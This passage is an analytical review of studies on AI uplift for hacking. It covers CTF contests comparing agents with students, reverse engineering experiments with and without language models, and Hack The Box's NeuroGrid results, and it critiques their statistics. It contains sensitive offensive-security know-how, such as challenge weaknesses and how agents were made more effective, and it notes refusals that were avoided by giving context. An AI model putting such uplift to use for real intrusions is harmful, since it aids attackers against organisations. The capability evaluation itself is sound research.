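The scaffold made a large difference. With the same model, Sonnet 4.5, the Cybench agent solved three challenges and the proprietary agent solved 12. The researchers attribute much of this difference to tools. Claude Code and the proprietary agent could type commands directly into a terminal and install whatever they needed. The academic agents relied on a fixed set of tools and on custom commands that may have been unfamiliar to the models. For example, the NYU agent's network tool couldn't hold an interactive session, which several web attacks need.

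A model's elicitation gap therefore depends on which agent and which team are compared. Against the average team, which solved 4.3 challenges, the gap for Sonnet 4.5 is 7.7 challenges with the proprietary agent but −1.3 with the Cybench agent. The gap is also negative for the winning human team, which outscored every agent. Some of the gap comes from the interface, because the students used a chat assistant while the agents had a terminal. That part would probably have been smaller if the students had used Claude Code.

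The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge with each model, and one success was enough, so their scores are higher than a single attempt would have given. With Sonnet 4.5, the spending limit rose from $3 on the first attempt to $5 and then $10. Students could also retry as often as they liked during the competition, which makes the comparison fairer. Claude Code had a further advantage because the researchers tested six versions of its instructions, with small changes such as a warning about pitfalls, and reported the best-performing one. A student would have had to choose a prompt without knowing how the others would do. The choice of prompt doesn't affect the second-place result, because the proprietary agent's developers say they simply told it to solve the challenge.

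All three models are now well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* ranks that model 77th of 241, down from second of 142 at release. The agents' scores are therefore a poor guide to how current agents would perform on these challenges, though the students' habits may better reflect how people use AI today.

### Reverse engineering and the other categories

Reverse engineering was the only category in which people did better than the agents. On average, 20% of human teams and 17% of agents solved each reverse engineering challenge, a lead of 3.5 percentage points. The paper reports a lead of 10.47 points because it adds up the differences on three challenges. The table gives the average solve rates for every category, with the four Sonnet 4.5 agents shown separately.

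| Category | Challenges | Human teams | All 12 agents | Agents with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20% | 17% | 42% |
| Cryptography | 3 | 47% | 50% | 75% |
| Forensics | 4 | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| Web | 2 | 7% | 21% | 38% |
| Other | 5 | 17% | 28% | 35% |

Agents using Sonnet 4.5 solved reverse engineering challenges about twice as often as the human teams. People led the category only because the agents' average includes agents with weaker models. The researchers' explanation is that reverse engineering needs many steps and awkward tools. That may still be right, since these challenges were among the slowest and most expensive for agents, but three challenges are too few to establish a general human advantage.

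Differences between individual challenges were often larger than those between categories. One cryptography challenge was solved by 63% of human teams but only a third of agents, while a logic challenge in the "other" category was solved by 44% of teams and 92% of agents. Tasks that are hard for people are evidently not always hard for agents, so a total score is little help in identifying which tasks a person could usefully take over.

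### How the students worked with the assistant

Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work by trial and error, testing ideas with the AI and fixing errors as they came up. Around 60% expected to refine solutions with it or ask it to check their own answers. In practice, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a brief instruction such as "solve this". Delegating work to the AI made up 38% of the interaction for a typical participant, while refining solutions, asking for checks and rejecting suggestions averaged 16%.

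Higher-scoring teams tended to hand whole challenges to the AI early on, then break the remaining ones into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams tended to start with specific requests and make broader ones later. For example, someone who began by asking for a particular command might end up asking "What should I try next?" The researchers suggest that the better teams used the AI to collect the easy points before putting their own effort into the rest.

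Most participants had said they would want to understand a command before running it. In the competition, they sent back the output of a command or script a median of 23 seconds after the assistant suggested it. They typically approved the assistant's proposed next steps within 14 seconds. By the researchers' measure, they rejected suggested commands or code less than 1% of the time. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and concluded that users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

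A student who works this way does by hand what an agent's scaffold does automatically, but more slowly and with less information, because the student may paste only part of a command's output while an agent sees all of it. The challenge author found that when people gave the AI only the original challenge text, it did at best as well as the autonomous agents.

Approving a command quickly is sometimes reasonable, because running a harmless command may be the fastest way to find out whether it works, especially in a competition where mistakes have minor consequences. On a real company's network, the same habit could set off alarms or break something the attacker needs.

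### Skill with AI and skill at hacking

Participants rated their own knowledge of AI and of hacking, and the highest scorers reported high levels of both. Of those who reported high AI expertise but little hacking knowledge, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% completed more than one challenge. Of those who reported neither kind of expertise, 85% completed one challenge or none. Of the three people who reported at least intermediate hacking expertise but little AI expertise, two completed one challenge or none.

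These results suggest that prompting is a separate skill from hacking and can partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. In the logs, users with more AI expertise tended to work through a challenge with the assistant in logical steps. They used prompting techniques of this kind in 66% of their interaction, compared with 23% for users with little AI expertise, and their tasks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 27%.

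The success rates apply to the tasks people gave the assistant, which ranged from writing a short script to solving a whole challenge. A user who breaks a challenge into easy tasks can therefore have a high success rate without capturing more flags. The rates also exclude tasks with an unknown outcome, which made up a third of the total (221, compared with 212 successes and 230 failures). One person coded the conversations and recoded 50 of them three weeks later. The results were reasonably consistent, but this doesn't show that the person's judgements were right.

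The skill groups were also small. The percentages for participants with low hacking and high AI expertise would fit a group of 11, of whom seven reached intermediate or high scores and ten completed several challenges. Only three participants were skilled hackers new to AI, too few to support a general claim about such people. Participants may also have misjudged their own skills, and those who are good with AI may simply know more about computers or learn faster. To test whether prompting skill itself raises scores, researchers would have to teach it to a random half of the participants.

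Hacking knowledge still mattered on the harder challenges. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, a clue the AI might not have noticed from the raw output. Lower-scoring teams often pasted in the output with little comment. When they lacked the knowledge to choose a direction, they kept following the assistant's suggestions on an approach that couldn't work. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) similarly reports gains for experienced teams at Hack The Box and weaker results for less skilled ones.

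People with little AI experience also accounted for 91% of the cases in which the assistant refused to help because of its safeguards. In one such case, a participant asked for a target's social security number without giving any context. Claude Code, by contrast, had instructions saying that it was solving a CTF challenge, which explained its requests from the start. Some of the elicitation gap may therefore come from people failing to explain that their request is legitimate. However, there were only 19 refusals in all, so other problems must account for most of the gap.

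### Asking again and hoping for a better answer

Some participants responded to a failed answer by asking the assistant to solve the whole challenge again, without adding anything new. Among the lowest-scoring teams with the least hacking knowledge, 23% of requests to solve a whole challenge were followed by another for the same challenge. The researchers call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine, because each attempt takes almost no effort and might produce a flag.

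Retrying can help when the attempts are independent, but not when each one repeats the same mistake. The agents benefited from retrying when the researchers gave them new attempts. The students, however, usually asked again in the same conversation, where the model still had its earlier failed answer in context and was likely to continue along the same lines.

A few participants, all beginners with AI, kept one conversation going for most or all of the competition, even though the researchers had told them not to. By the end, the model's context contained old challenges and abandoned ideas alongside the current problem. Starting a new conversation requires no hacking knowledge, so brief advice could probably reduce this part of the elicitation gap.

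The study is less clear about how badly answer shopping performed. The main text gives it a 13% success rate, well below the 27% for novices overall, but the appendix defines the same figure as the proportion of repeated requests that ended in failure. If the appendix is right, the 13% isn't evidence that repetition was worse than novices' usual approach. The argument about repeated mistakes in one conversation still holds, but the study doesn't establish how much those mistakes hurt novices' results.

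Agents can also repeat themselves. In one challenge, contestants had to turn a story into a program. Claude Code misinterpreted the story, wrote a solution that failed, and kept rewriting the same logic in different code until it ran out of time. Haiku 3.5 often started over, rereading the challenge and repeating its first checks, and lost its progress.

With enough automation, this can become guessing on a much larger scale. *Skill or Shortcut?*, a Carnegie Mellon CyLab study of AI use in a student competition, describes participants in 2026 whose agents submitted large numbers of wrong flags faster than a person could. The competition could let an agent try again after a wrong flag, but a real target might not allow another attempt.

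### Novices who used the assistant to learn

Some beginners asked the assistant for explanations instead of the flag. User 21, a participant with no experience in any category, repeatedly asked for information and used the answers to give the assistant better tasks. This person completed several challenges and had the second-highest score among those with no experience. They said afterwards that their main limitation had been not knowing what to ask.

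User 21 also said that the assistant had helped them solve challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise. That may be true, but Meta's volunteers were poor judges of how much their chatbot had helped. The beginners who did well asked better questions and kept going after failures, so persistence could explain some of their success, and they might also have done well with a search engine.

William & Mary quotes another beginner, first-year student Kevin Wang, who called AI a "stepping stone". He thought it carried out his strategies very well but was weaker at thinking for itself. The better teams worked in a way that fits this view, giving the model a direction and leaving much of the execution to it. But the best agents chose their own strategies and still beat most teams, which fits his view less well.

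The learning may not last without the AI. The researchers cite a programming study in which AI hints helped learners fix errors, but the advantage disappeared once they lost the hints. This would matter less to an attacker who keeps the AI, because the attack depends on what the person and the model can do together. It matters much more to a teacher, or to an attacker who might lose access halfway through.

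### What a person could add to an agent

The researchers examined three challenges that Claude Code, the NYU agent and the Cybench agent had all failed. In the one about the story, the agents couldn't write a working solution. In a reverse engineering challenge, Claude Code and the NYU agent found the hash, a scrambled form of the password, but couldn't crack it. The third challenge used firmware, a device's built-in software, from custom hardware. The agents identified the type of device but lacked the knowledge to recover the hidden data. The NYU agent got furthest by switching to other analysis tools.

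One human team used the AI to solve the whole first part of the firmware challenge, getting further than any of these agents. Its members had added specific questions and technical information to their prompts. A second team, which mostly copied the challenge and command output into the chat, made no progress. Two teams on one challenge are too few to estimate the benefit reliably, but in the first team's case, human knowledge got more out of the AI than it achieved alone.

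The test environment may have lowered the agents' scores. Some agents lacked administrator rights, which restricted the tools they could use. The researchers argue that this did not affect the agents' overall performance, but they also blame problems with the environment for stopping progress on the firmware challenge. If they are right about the firmware challenge, at least some of the agents' scores are too low.

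The developers of the proprietary agent returned to the five challenges it had failed with Sonnet 4.5, with a person watching and occasionally helping. They solved two of them, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700, which would have won the competition. In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to examine the code without running the program, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to search the code more widely.

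The researchers call this "pair hacking" and see it as the most effective way to use these agents. The result shows that a few interventions can turn a failed run into a successful one. But the developers knew which challenges had failed and had time to study why, and they did not compare the assisted runs with another unaided attempt. Supplying the password list fixed a problem with the test machine that a better set-up could have avoided. Because nobody measured what the helper could have done alone, the extra 800 points don't establish human–AI synergy as defined earlier.

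A larger set of student contests provides some support for giving agents more control. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of working in the 2025 competition at Cyber Security Awareness Week, an international student event. Teams could guide a model through a conversation, build an autonomous agent, or combine the two. Teams that used autonomous or combined approaches completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tools. However, teams weren't randomly assigned, and those able to build an agent may already have been better at hacking. The organisers also gave extra credit for autonomous approaches, which may have drawn more ambitious teams to use them.

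Xi and colleagues had a better check on how teams obtained their answers. Teams had to provide a conversation log or a record of the agent's actions for every flag, and the organisers gave no points if it contained the correct flag but didn't show how the flag was found. A similar rule at TribeCTF would have shown how much participants relied on AI other than CTFriend.

### The missing group without AI

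TribeCTF had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the study can't measure uplift. It measured A and a version of T, but not H. A beginner who captured three flags with CTFriend might have captured none without it, or all three with a search engine. The large differences between people with high and low AI expertise don't measure uplift either, because both groups had AI and the more expert group may have done better even without it.

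According to William & Mary's *Tribe Cyber* page, TribeCTF 2026 included a new competition without AI tools, called CAGE. Such a contest could supply the missing result if the organisers used the same challenges in both competitions and randomly assigned people to them. If entrants chose for themselves, those most confident in their own hacking might pick the competition without AI, which would make AI look less helpful than it is.

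## Reverse engineering by experts and novices with and without a language model

*Decompiling the synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) had 48 people reverse engineer two programs, one with an AI assistant and one without. With the assistant, novices gained understanding about twice as fast, and there was no longer a significant difference between them and the experts. Experts gained little or nothing. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, summarises this as AI closing the gap between novices and experts, but the evidence that novices improved is stronger than the evidence that they caught up.

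### Why attackers and defenders take programs apart

When a compiler turns source code into instructions for the processor, it usually discards most of the programmer's descriptive names and comments, because the processor doesn't need them. A reverse engineer has to work out what the program does from what is left. Decompilers such as IDA Pro help by translating the instructions back into something like source code, but with placeholder names. In one function from the study, sub_2609, the decompiler shows a loop that shifts and combines the variables v4, v5 and v6. The AI identified the function as decrypting data with the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA). An analyst who didn't recognise TEA could spend a long time on those few lines.

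Defenders use reverse engineering to study malware, investigate break-ins and look for vulnerabilities in software they didn't write. Attackers use the same skills to find weaknesses they can exploit, or to disable licence checks and copy protection. An AI that speeds up this work can help either side. Understanding a program is only one part of an attack, so better reverse engineering doesn't necessarily lead to more break-ins.

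### The study's design

Basque and colleagues recruited mainly through personal and professional connections, and looked for people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. Of the participants, 24 classed themselves as experts and 24 as novices. The experts reported an average of six years' experience and the novices two. These novices were probably much more skilled than RAND's, some of whom started with no knowledge.

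The researchers wrote two programs of about 450 lines each. The first, RPC, is a server that accepts commands through a custom protocol. To read its secret file, an attacker has to find the administrator's name in the code, guess a key that depends on the clock, and send the right sequence of operations. The second, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager. A flaw lets any user read a hash of the administrator's key, and the key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities.

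Each participant analysed both programs in random order and had the AI for one of them, chosen at random. This avoids the main weakness of Meta's study, in which everyone used the model in the second hour. Participants had IDA Pro, a text editor and a web browser for both programs. When the AI was on, they could right-click a function and ask the model to summarise it, identify a known algorithm, suggest names, explain a library function or look for vulnerabilities. They could also ask other questions in a chat box. The default model was GPT-4o, but participants could switch to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro or either of two other OpenAI models.

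Participants only had to describe how an attacker could capture the flag. Two researchers graded each of the 96 write-ups from 0 to 8. Seven points were for specific discoveries, such as the flaw in the key, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution. The graders agreed on 98% of the individual points.

### Understanding per minute

The study's main measure is the understanding rate:

understanding rate = score ÷ minutes spent

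Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a statistically significant increase (about 98% before rounding, p = 0.03). Experts' average rate was slightly higher with AI, but the difference was not significant.

Basque and colleagues also give a rate of 0.06 for novices without AI, in a check that the self-described experts really were better. This figure is probably an average over all sessions, including those with AI, because it lies between the novices' rates without AI (0.04) and with it (0.07). The scores in the same check, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, also match the averages over all sessions. If so, the 98% gain stands, but the check doesn't show how the two groups compared without AI. If novices without AI did have a rate of 0.06, most of the gain would disappear.

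A rate can rise because people understand more or because they stop sooner. A novice who scores 3 points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04 points per minute. The rate rises to 0.07 if the novice scores just over 5 in the same time, which may put them much closer to a working attack. It also rises to 0.07 if the novice still scores 3 but stops after 43 minutes, with the same incomplete solution. Participants decided for themselves when they had finished, and the researchers don't report scores and times separately for sessions with and without AI. They also don't report how many people in each condition earned the point for a complete solution, which would be the closest equivalent to a successful attack.

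The scoring may also favour the AI. Across both programs, five of the 14 points for specific discoveries were for naming standard algorithms such as TEA. A novice could earn one of these points with a right-click. Recognising algorithms is part of reverse engineering, but someone who can name all five may still not know how to get the flag.

The programs may not have been equally difficult. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between them, but average scores over all sessions were more than a point higher on RPC than on Secrets. The paper's table of survey answers shows that only 31 of the 48 participants agreed that the two were similarly difficult, although its text gives 43. If chance had given 15 of the 24 novices the AI on RPC and nine on Secrets, that imbalance would have raised their average score with AI by about a third of a point, or 11%, which is too little to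 explain a doubling.

### Whether novices caught up with experts

The claim that novices reached expert level rests on a test that found no significant difference between the two groups. With 24 people in each group, the test would detect a true gap of half a standard deviation only about 40% of the time. The gap would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Novices with AI could therefore have remained well behind experts without the test detecting it.

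The ten participants who scored fastest with AI were five novices and five experts, who averaged 0.17 points a minute. The ten slowest were nine novices and one expert, who averaged 0.02. If skill no longer mattered once people had AI, a split as uneven as the one in the bottom ten would occur in only about one in a hundred studies. That calculation was made after seeing the result, so it proves little by itself, but it is consistent with AI bringing some novices up to the level of the best experts and leaving others far behind.

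It is also unclear whether novices gained more than experts. One group's gain can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the true gains are similar, and the researchers report no test of the difference. They also describe methods for comparing independent groups, although each person worked both with and without AI. Comparing each person's two results would probably have given a more precise estimate, because people differ so much in skill.

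A smaller trial is too imprecise to settle any of this. *REx86* (2025) describes a language model that was further trained on assembly code and tested with students in a malware course. Within three hours, 53% of the students with this model worked out the purpose of a malware sample, compared with 31% of those with the original model and 33% (three of nine) of those with no AI. The differences were not statistically significant. The models were also small enough to run on a gaming computer, so the result is a poor guide to how much stronger models would have helped.

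### Standard algorithms and custom code

The AI was most useful on code that many programmers had written before. The two programs contained 13 functions that implemented well-known algorithms, and the AI named these accurately 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the other 37 functions, the AI was right 57% of the time and people 65%, but the difference was not significant.

Experts with AI worked through four of the standard functions about 2.4 times as fast as experts without it, but took more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. The researchers interpret this as experts shifting effort from routine code to unfamiliar code. That may be a sensible use of the saved time, but there is no sign that it raised experts' overall rate. Experts may also have taken longer on the custom functions because the AI's explanations confused them, and the times alone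 don't show whether they were confused or chose to look more closely.

The experts seem to have thought the AI helped more than their results showed. In the survey afterwards, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that it had helped them understand functions faster, so at least 20 of the 24 experts did. It did help the experts understand the standard algorithms faster. EURECOM compares the experts' results with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI.

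### More names and comments, but no more understanding

As reverse engineers work, they replace placeholder names, correct data types and add comments. Basque and colleagues counted these additions as a measure of output. With AI, the average number rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices, increases of 56% and 63%. (The abstract gives "at least 66%", which the averages don't support.)

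People who added more names and comments by hand tended to score higher, but the number the AI added directly was not related to scores. An evaluation that counted names and comments would have shown a large gain for experts using the AI, even though they understood the programs no faster.

The researchers suggest that naming a function helps a person understand it, because they have to decide what the function does. When the AI supplies the name, the person can skip that step. Understanding may also come first, since a function is easier to name once you understand it. But participants who asked the AI for a summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates. They did this 154 times, far more often than any other combination of AI help and manual work associated with a higher rate.

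An experiment with ordinary source code gives some support to the idea that people understand a program better when they write it themselves than when they produce it with a language model. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants looked for changes that the researchers had made to programs. They found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. However, the experiment tested what people learn by creating programs, whereas reverse engineers study programs that someone else wrote.

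If the AI correctly labels the one function that contains the flaw, an attacker may not need to understand the rest of the program. That understanding matters more when the labels are wrong or when the attacker has to adapt to something the AI's analysis didn't cover.

### False leads about vulnerabilities

Asking the AI to find vulnerabilities was associated with lower scores. Participants used this feature for only 34 of their 1,517 requests to the AI. Three of them then reported a buffer overflow in RPC that did not exist. (A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker write more data into a block of memory than it can hold.) The AI had suggested the flaw in a different function each time. These three participants spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned and submitted a wrong solution early, according to the researchers' conference slides.

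The slides report three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. But all three came from the 34 requests to find vulnerabilities, so about 9% is a better measure of the risk of using that feature. Even this is probably too low, because the researchers counted only false leads that ended up in write-ups. One expert mentioned that the AI had reported a memory flaw that didn't exist, and a person who recognises such a mistake leaves it out of the solution.

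About 20% of the write-ups in the paper contained a misunderstanding of some kind, but half of these came from people working without AI. The paper therefore doesn't support EURECOM's much higher figure, that AI suggestions caused false leads in about 20% of sessions.

The AI may not have caused all of the lower scores either. Participants who were already lost may have been more likely to ask the AI to find the vulnerability, and would have scored badly anyway. The three invented overflows are stronger evidence of harm, because the researchers could trace each one from the AI's answer to the participant's solution.

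Participants could not run the programs or use a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the analyst can inspect it. In ordinary work, they could have sent the server an overlong input and seen whether it crashed. The study may therefore exaggerate the harm from false leads. It may also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because running a program is another way to find out what an unfamiliar function does. The programs also contained no obfuscation, the scrambling that malware authors often use to make code hard to read. Survey respondents had said that language models were less effective on obfuscated code.

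### How the most successful participants used the AI

Experts and novices used the AI about equally: experts made 728 requests and novices made 789. The ten participants with the highest rates and the ten with the lowest made similar numbers of requests, but the bottom ten asked about each function an average of 3.43 times, compared with 1.71 for the top ten. This looks like the answer shopping at TribeCTF, where weaker teams kept repeating the same request.

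Nine of the top ten participants generally made all their AI requests about a function the first time they looked at it. The researchers recommend this, and an early summary may well be the best use of the AI. However, they ranked participants by points per minute, which favors people who understand functions quickly. Those people have no reason to come back and ask about a function again, so asking early may be a result of doing well.

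Previous experience using AI for reverse engineering made no measurable difference, whereas at TribeCTF people who were good with AI did much better. This is probably because the right-click features came with prompts the researchers had written, so a novice only had to know which function to click on, not what to ask or how to describe the problem. If that is the explanation, better software could remove part of the user elicitation gap without training users.

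### The same programs with 2026 models

The participants worked in 2024 and 2025 with models of the GPT-4o generation, which could see the functions people showed them but couldn't explore the program themselves. Later in 2026, some of the same researchers gave the two programs to autonomous agents in *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), testing nine models with five runs each per program. The agents could use IDA Pro but, like the people, couldn't run the programs. The table shows average scores for four of the models and for the 48 people, whom the researchers ranked by understanding rate. The scores are out of 7, excluding the point for a complete solution.

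| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues avoided the statistical problem in the earlier claim about novices. They point out that a test for a difference cannot show that two groups are the same, so they tested whether each agent was more than one point worse than the top ten people. They ruled this out for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on both programs. These three agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

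The table's three human groups include all 48 participants, about half of whom would have had AI on any given program. The human scores therefore mix H and T, so subtracting them from the agents' scores gives neither the AI's lead over people alone nor the user elicitation gap. The earlier study didn't run its own models as agents, so it has no A to compare with its T. GPT-4o helped novices, but it would probably have done badly alone, given Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores.

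The agents may have had an unfair advantage. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, and the researchers can't rule out that the models had seen them. Another language model, GPT-5.1, graded the agents' write-ups, although it matched the consensus of human graders on 94.5% of a sample of points. The programs were also small enough for an agent to read nearly everything. By contrast, the researchers estimate that the full decompiled code of 39% of Windows applications would not fit in even a one-million-token context window.

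The agents worked differently from the people. On RPC, about 86% of a typical high-scoring person's function views were return visits, compared with 8% for the best agents. The highest-scoring agents never renamed a function or added a comment, though they had the tools to do both. Naming things may help people because they can't keep a whole program in mind. An agent that can hold the code in its context seems to need names less, at least for small programs.

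The agents' scores also depended on how they received the code. Gemma 4 31B, a model that can run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to fetch the code piece by piece and 6.8 when its prompt contained the whole decompiled program. A novice might therefore get much more from a small model by copying the whole program into the chat than by asking about individual functions.

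No one appears to have used 2026 models to repeat the comparison between people with and without AI. For *BinXSight*, Liu et al. (2026) asked 27 experienced reverse engineers to analyse programs themselves and then rate AI summaries of those programs. The engineers liked the summaries, but the study doesn't show whether the summaries would have helped them work faster or understand more.

The 2024–2025 study's finding that experts gain little is probably the one that most needs repeating. Those experts' assistant was good at standard algorithms, which they could often recognise themselves. An expert today could give the whole program to an agent and check its write-up 11 minutes later. Whether that saves time depends on how long the checking takes, which nobody has measured on these programs.

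## Human-only and AI-assisted teams at Hack The Box

None of the studies described so far tested more than 157 people. In November 2025, Hack The Box, the company whose practice machines Meta had used, ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition with 36 challenges and more than a thousand active teams. Some teams entered with AI agents, while others attempted the same challenges in a separate human-only event. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, put the AI teams' solve rate at 3.2 times that of the human-only teams.

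Unlike RAND, which assigned people at random, Hack The Box let teams choose their side, so the difference between the sides doesn't measure uplift. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, and in the report it advised heads of corporate security to train their staff in both security and the use of agents. This is a reason to look closely at which figures it put in the headlines, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

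### How many challenges the teams solved

| | Human-only teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Solved at least one | 441 (46%) | 87 (72.5%) |
| Solve rate, very easy challenges | 19.1% | 42.6% |
| Solve rate, easy challenges | 5.9% | 20.1% |
| Solve rate, teams with at least one solve | 16% | 27% |
| Challenges solved by the best team | 36 | 32 |

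Hack The Box gives 73.3% as the share of AI teams that solved at least one challenge, but 87 of 120 is 72.5%. Its report and press release also differ on which teams the 27% and 16% describe. The report's cover applies both figures to teams that completed at least one challenge, while the press release compares the 27% with 16% for "top human-only teams". The cover must be right, because 27% of 36 challenges is only about ten, and 0ca (2025) describes in *Neurogrid CTF* coming fifth among the AI entrants with about 30.

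Counting teams that solved nothing, the average AI team solved about 20% of the challenges and the average human-only team about 7%. That is roughly seven challenges against fewer than three, a ratio of 2.7. Hack The Box gets 3.2 because it calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios. This stops the most popular challenges from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. *Neurogrid CTF*, a write-up by diemoeve, who competed alone and finished in the top four of the human-only event, mentions a secure coding challenge with only three human solves. If six AI teams solved it, its ratio would be 16. If the other 35 challenges averaged 2.8, this one would raise the overall average to about 3.2.

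The difficulty level at which the AI teams' advantage seems largest also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 2.4 times that of human-only teams on very easy challenges, 3.89 times on medium ones and 2.97 times on hard ones, and concludes that companies should give AI to mid-career staff first. In percentage points, however, the AI teams' lead was almost certainly largest on very easy challenges, where it was 23.5 points, compared with 14.2 on easy ones. For the lead on medium challenges to exceed 23.5 points at a ratio of 3.89, human-only teams would have had to solve over 8% of those challenges, but they solved only 5.9% of the easy ones.

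The AI teams probably had their biggest lead in challenges solved at the top of the field, even though the ratio fell from 3.2 across the field to 1.69 among the top 5% of each side. That fall is the basis for the claim that AI helps weaker teams most, but strong teams have less room to multiply their score, because a team that solves 20 of 36 challenges can't do more than 1.8 times better. The top 5% comprises about six AI teams and 48 human-only teams. If those six solved about 29 challenges each, which is plausible given 0ca's result, a ratio of 1.69 implies about 17 for the human-only teams, a gap of 12. Averaging ratios may exaggerate this gap, as it did for the whole field, but correcting for that still leaves about eight, compared with an average gap of between four and five across the field.

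The ratios for individual subjects range from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, but they are even less reliable because each subject had only about four challenges. Hack The Box says humans compete best in creative subjects such as coding and reverse engineering, but its ratios for both are above 2, so the gap was smaller in forensics. According to 0ca, the three challenges that no AI team solved were two on exploiting memory flaws and one on blockchain. Hack The Box reports one of the largest AI advantages in blockchain.

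### How AI could help beginners and hinder them

The press release says that AI "levels the playing field", referring to how many challenges teams solved. IT Brief New Zealand ran the same results under a headline saying that AI hinders rookies. That headline rests on a figure for speed in the press release, which says that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than their human-only counterparts and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

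AI can help teams and still raise the median solve time. Hack The Box calculates that median only among teams that solved the challenge, so, like RAND's finishing times, it leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose 100 similar teams attempt an easy challenge without AI, and the six strongest solve it in two hours each. With AI, those six need one hour, and another 14 teams solve it in four hours. The median rises from two hours to four, so AI appears to slow teams down, even though it made the strongest teams twice as fast and enabled 14 others to succeed. These times are invented, but the solve rates of 6% and 20% are close to NeuroGrid's for easy challenges.

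Among the top 5%, AI teams were 312% faster, taking about a quarter of the time. They were 186% faster among the top 10% and 43% faster across all teams with a solve. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* instead reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across the whole field. The two figures could both be right if one is a median and the other a mean, because a few agents that got stuck for a day would raise the mean without much effect on the median.

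The press release presents the speed figures as "up to 4.1x more output" for elite teams, but the solve rate of elite AI-assisted teams was only 1.69 times that of elite human-only teams. Finishing each challenge in a quarter of the time quadruples output only if the team always has another challenge it can solve.

Hack The Box doesn't explain when it started timing each challenge. If it started at the beginning of the event, some of the speed advantage comes from working on many challenges at once. 0ca spread the 36 challenges over six machines and later wished they had started every challenge immediately. A person competing alone has to leave most challenges untouched for hours. Working in parallel would also help an attacker with many targets, but that is a different advantage from solving any one challenge faster.

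Hack The Box also warns of a "productivity illusion", in which juniors with AI solve more without becoming more skilled. That may well happen, but the competition recorded only solves and times, so its results can't show what anyone learned.

### CAI and the other AI entrants

CAI, an agent framework made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, won the AI event. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it captured 41 of 45 flags and took the $50,000 prize. Some of the 36 challenges had several flags. If the four missing flags came from four different challenges, CAI solved 32, which matches Hack The Box's figure for the best AI team. The news page "Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI*" gives the result as 41 of 45 "challenges", but the event had only 36.

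CAI won this contest against other AI teams, so the victory doesn't support the company's wider claim that CAI outperforms elite human teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues base that claim on four other contests from 2025. In one, CAI ranked 22nd when they stopped it after three hours, and 859th of 8,129 teams at the end. Early rankings favor an agent that can start on everything at once. In another contest, run by the industrial security company Dragos, CAI led at seven to eight hours but finished sixth. Its developers paused it after 24 hours, but it had scored nothing since 20.3 hours, so the pause explains only part of the fall.

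The claim that CAI was 37% faster than elite humans also comes from the Dragos contest. It compares CAI's points per hour on the way to 10,000 points with the average of the top five human teams. One of those teams took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points, and without it CAI's advantage falls to 18%. CAI was 3% faster than the fastest human team, a lead of about ten minutes.

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences on a set of 54 challenges. CAI was 11 times as fast as people overall, although people were faster in three of the five difficulty categories. The human times add up to almost ten days for the very easy challenges and about three hours for the hardest category, so they probably include long periods when nobody was working.

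It is hard to tell how much of CAI's result at NeuroGrid was its own work. Its makers call it autonomous but also mention humans "teleoperating" it. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* describes human oversight as optional, while *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), about the Dragos contest, mentions "minor intervention to guide the exercises". 0ca's account is similarly mixed. They say they solved nothing manually and only supervised, which included encouraging agents that had given up to try something else. But they also list five challenges solved in a "human-in-the-loop" phase, working interactively with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a code editor.

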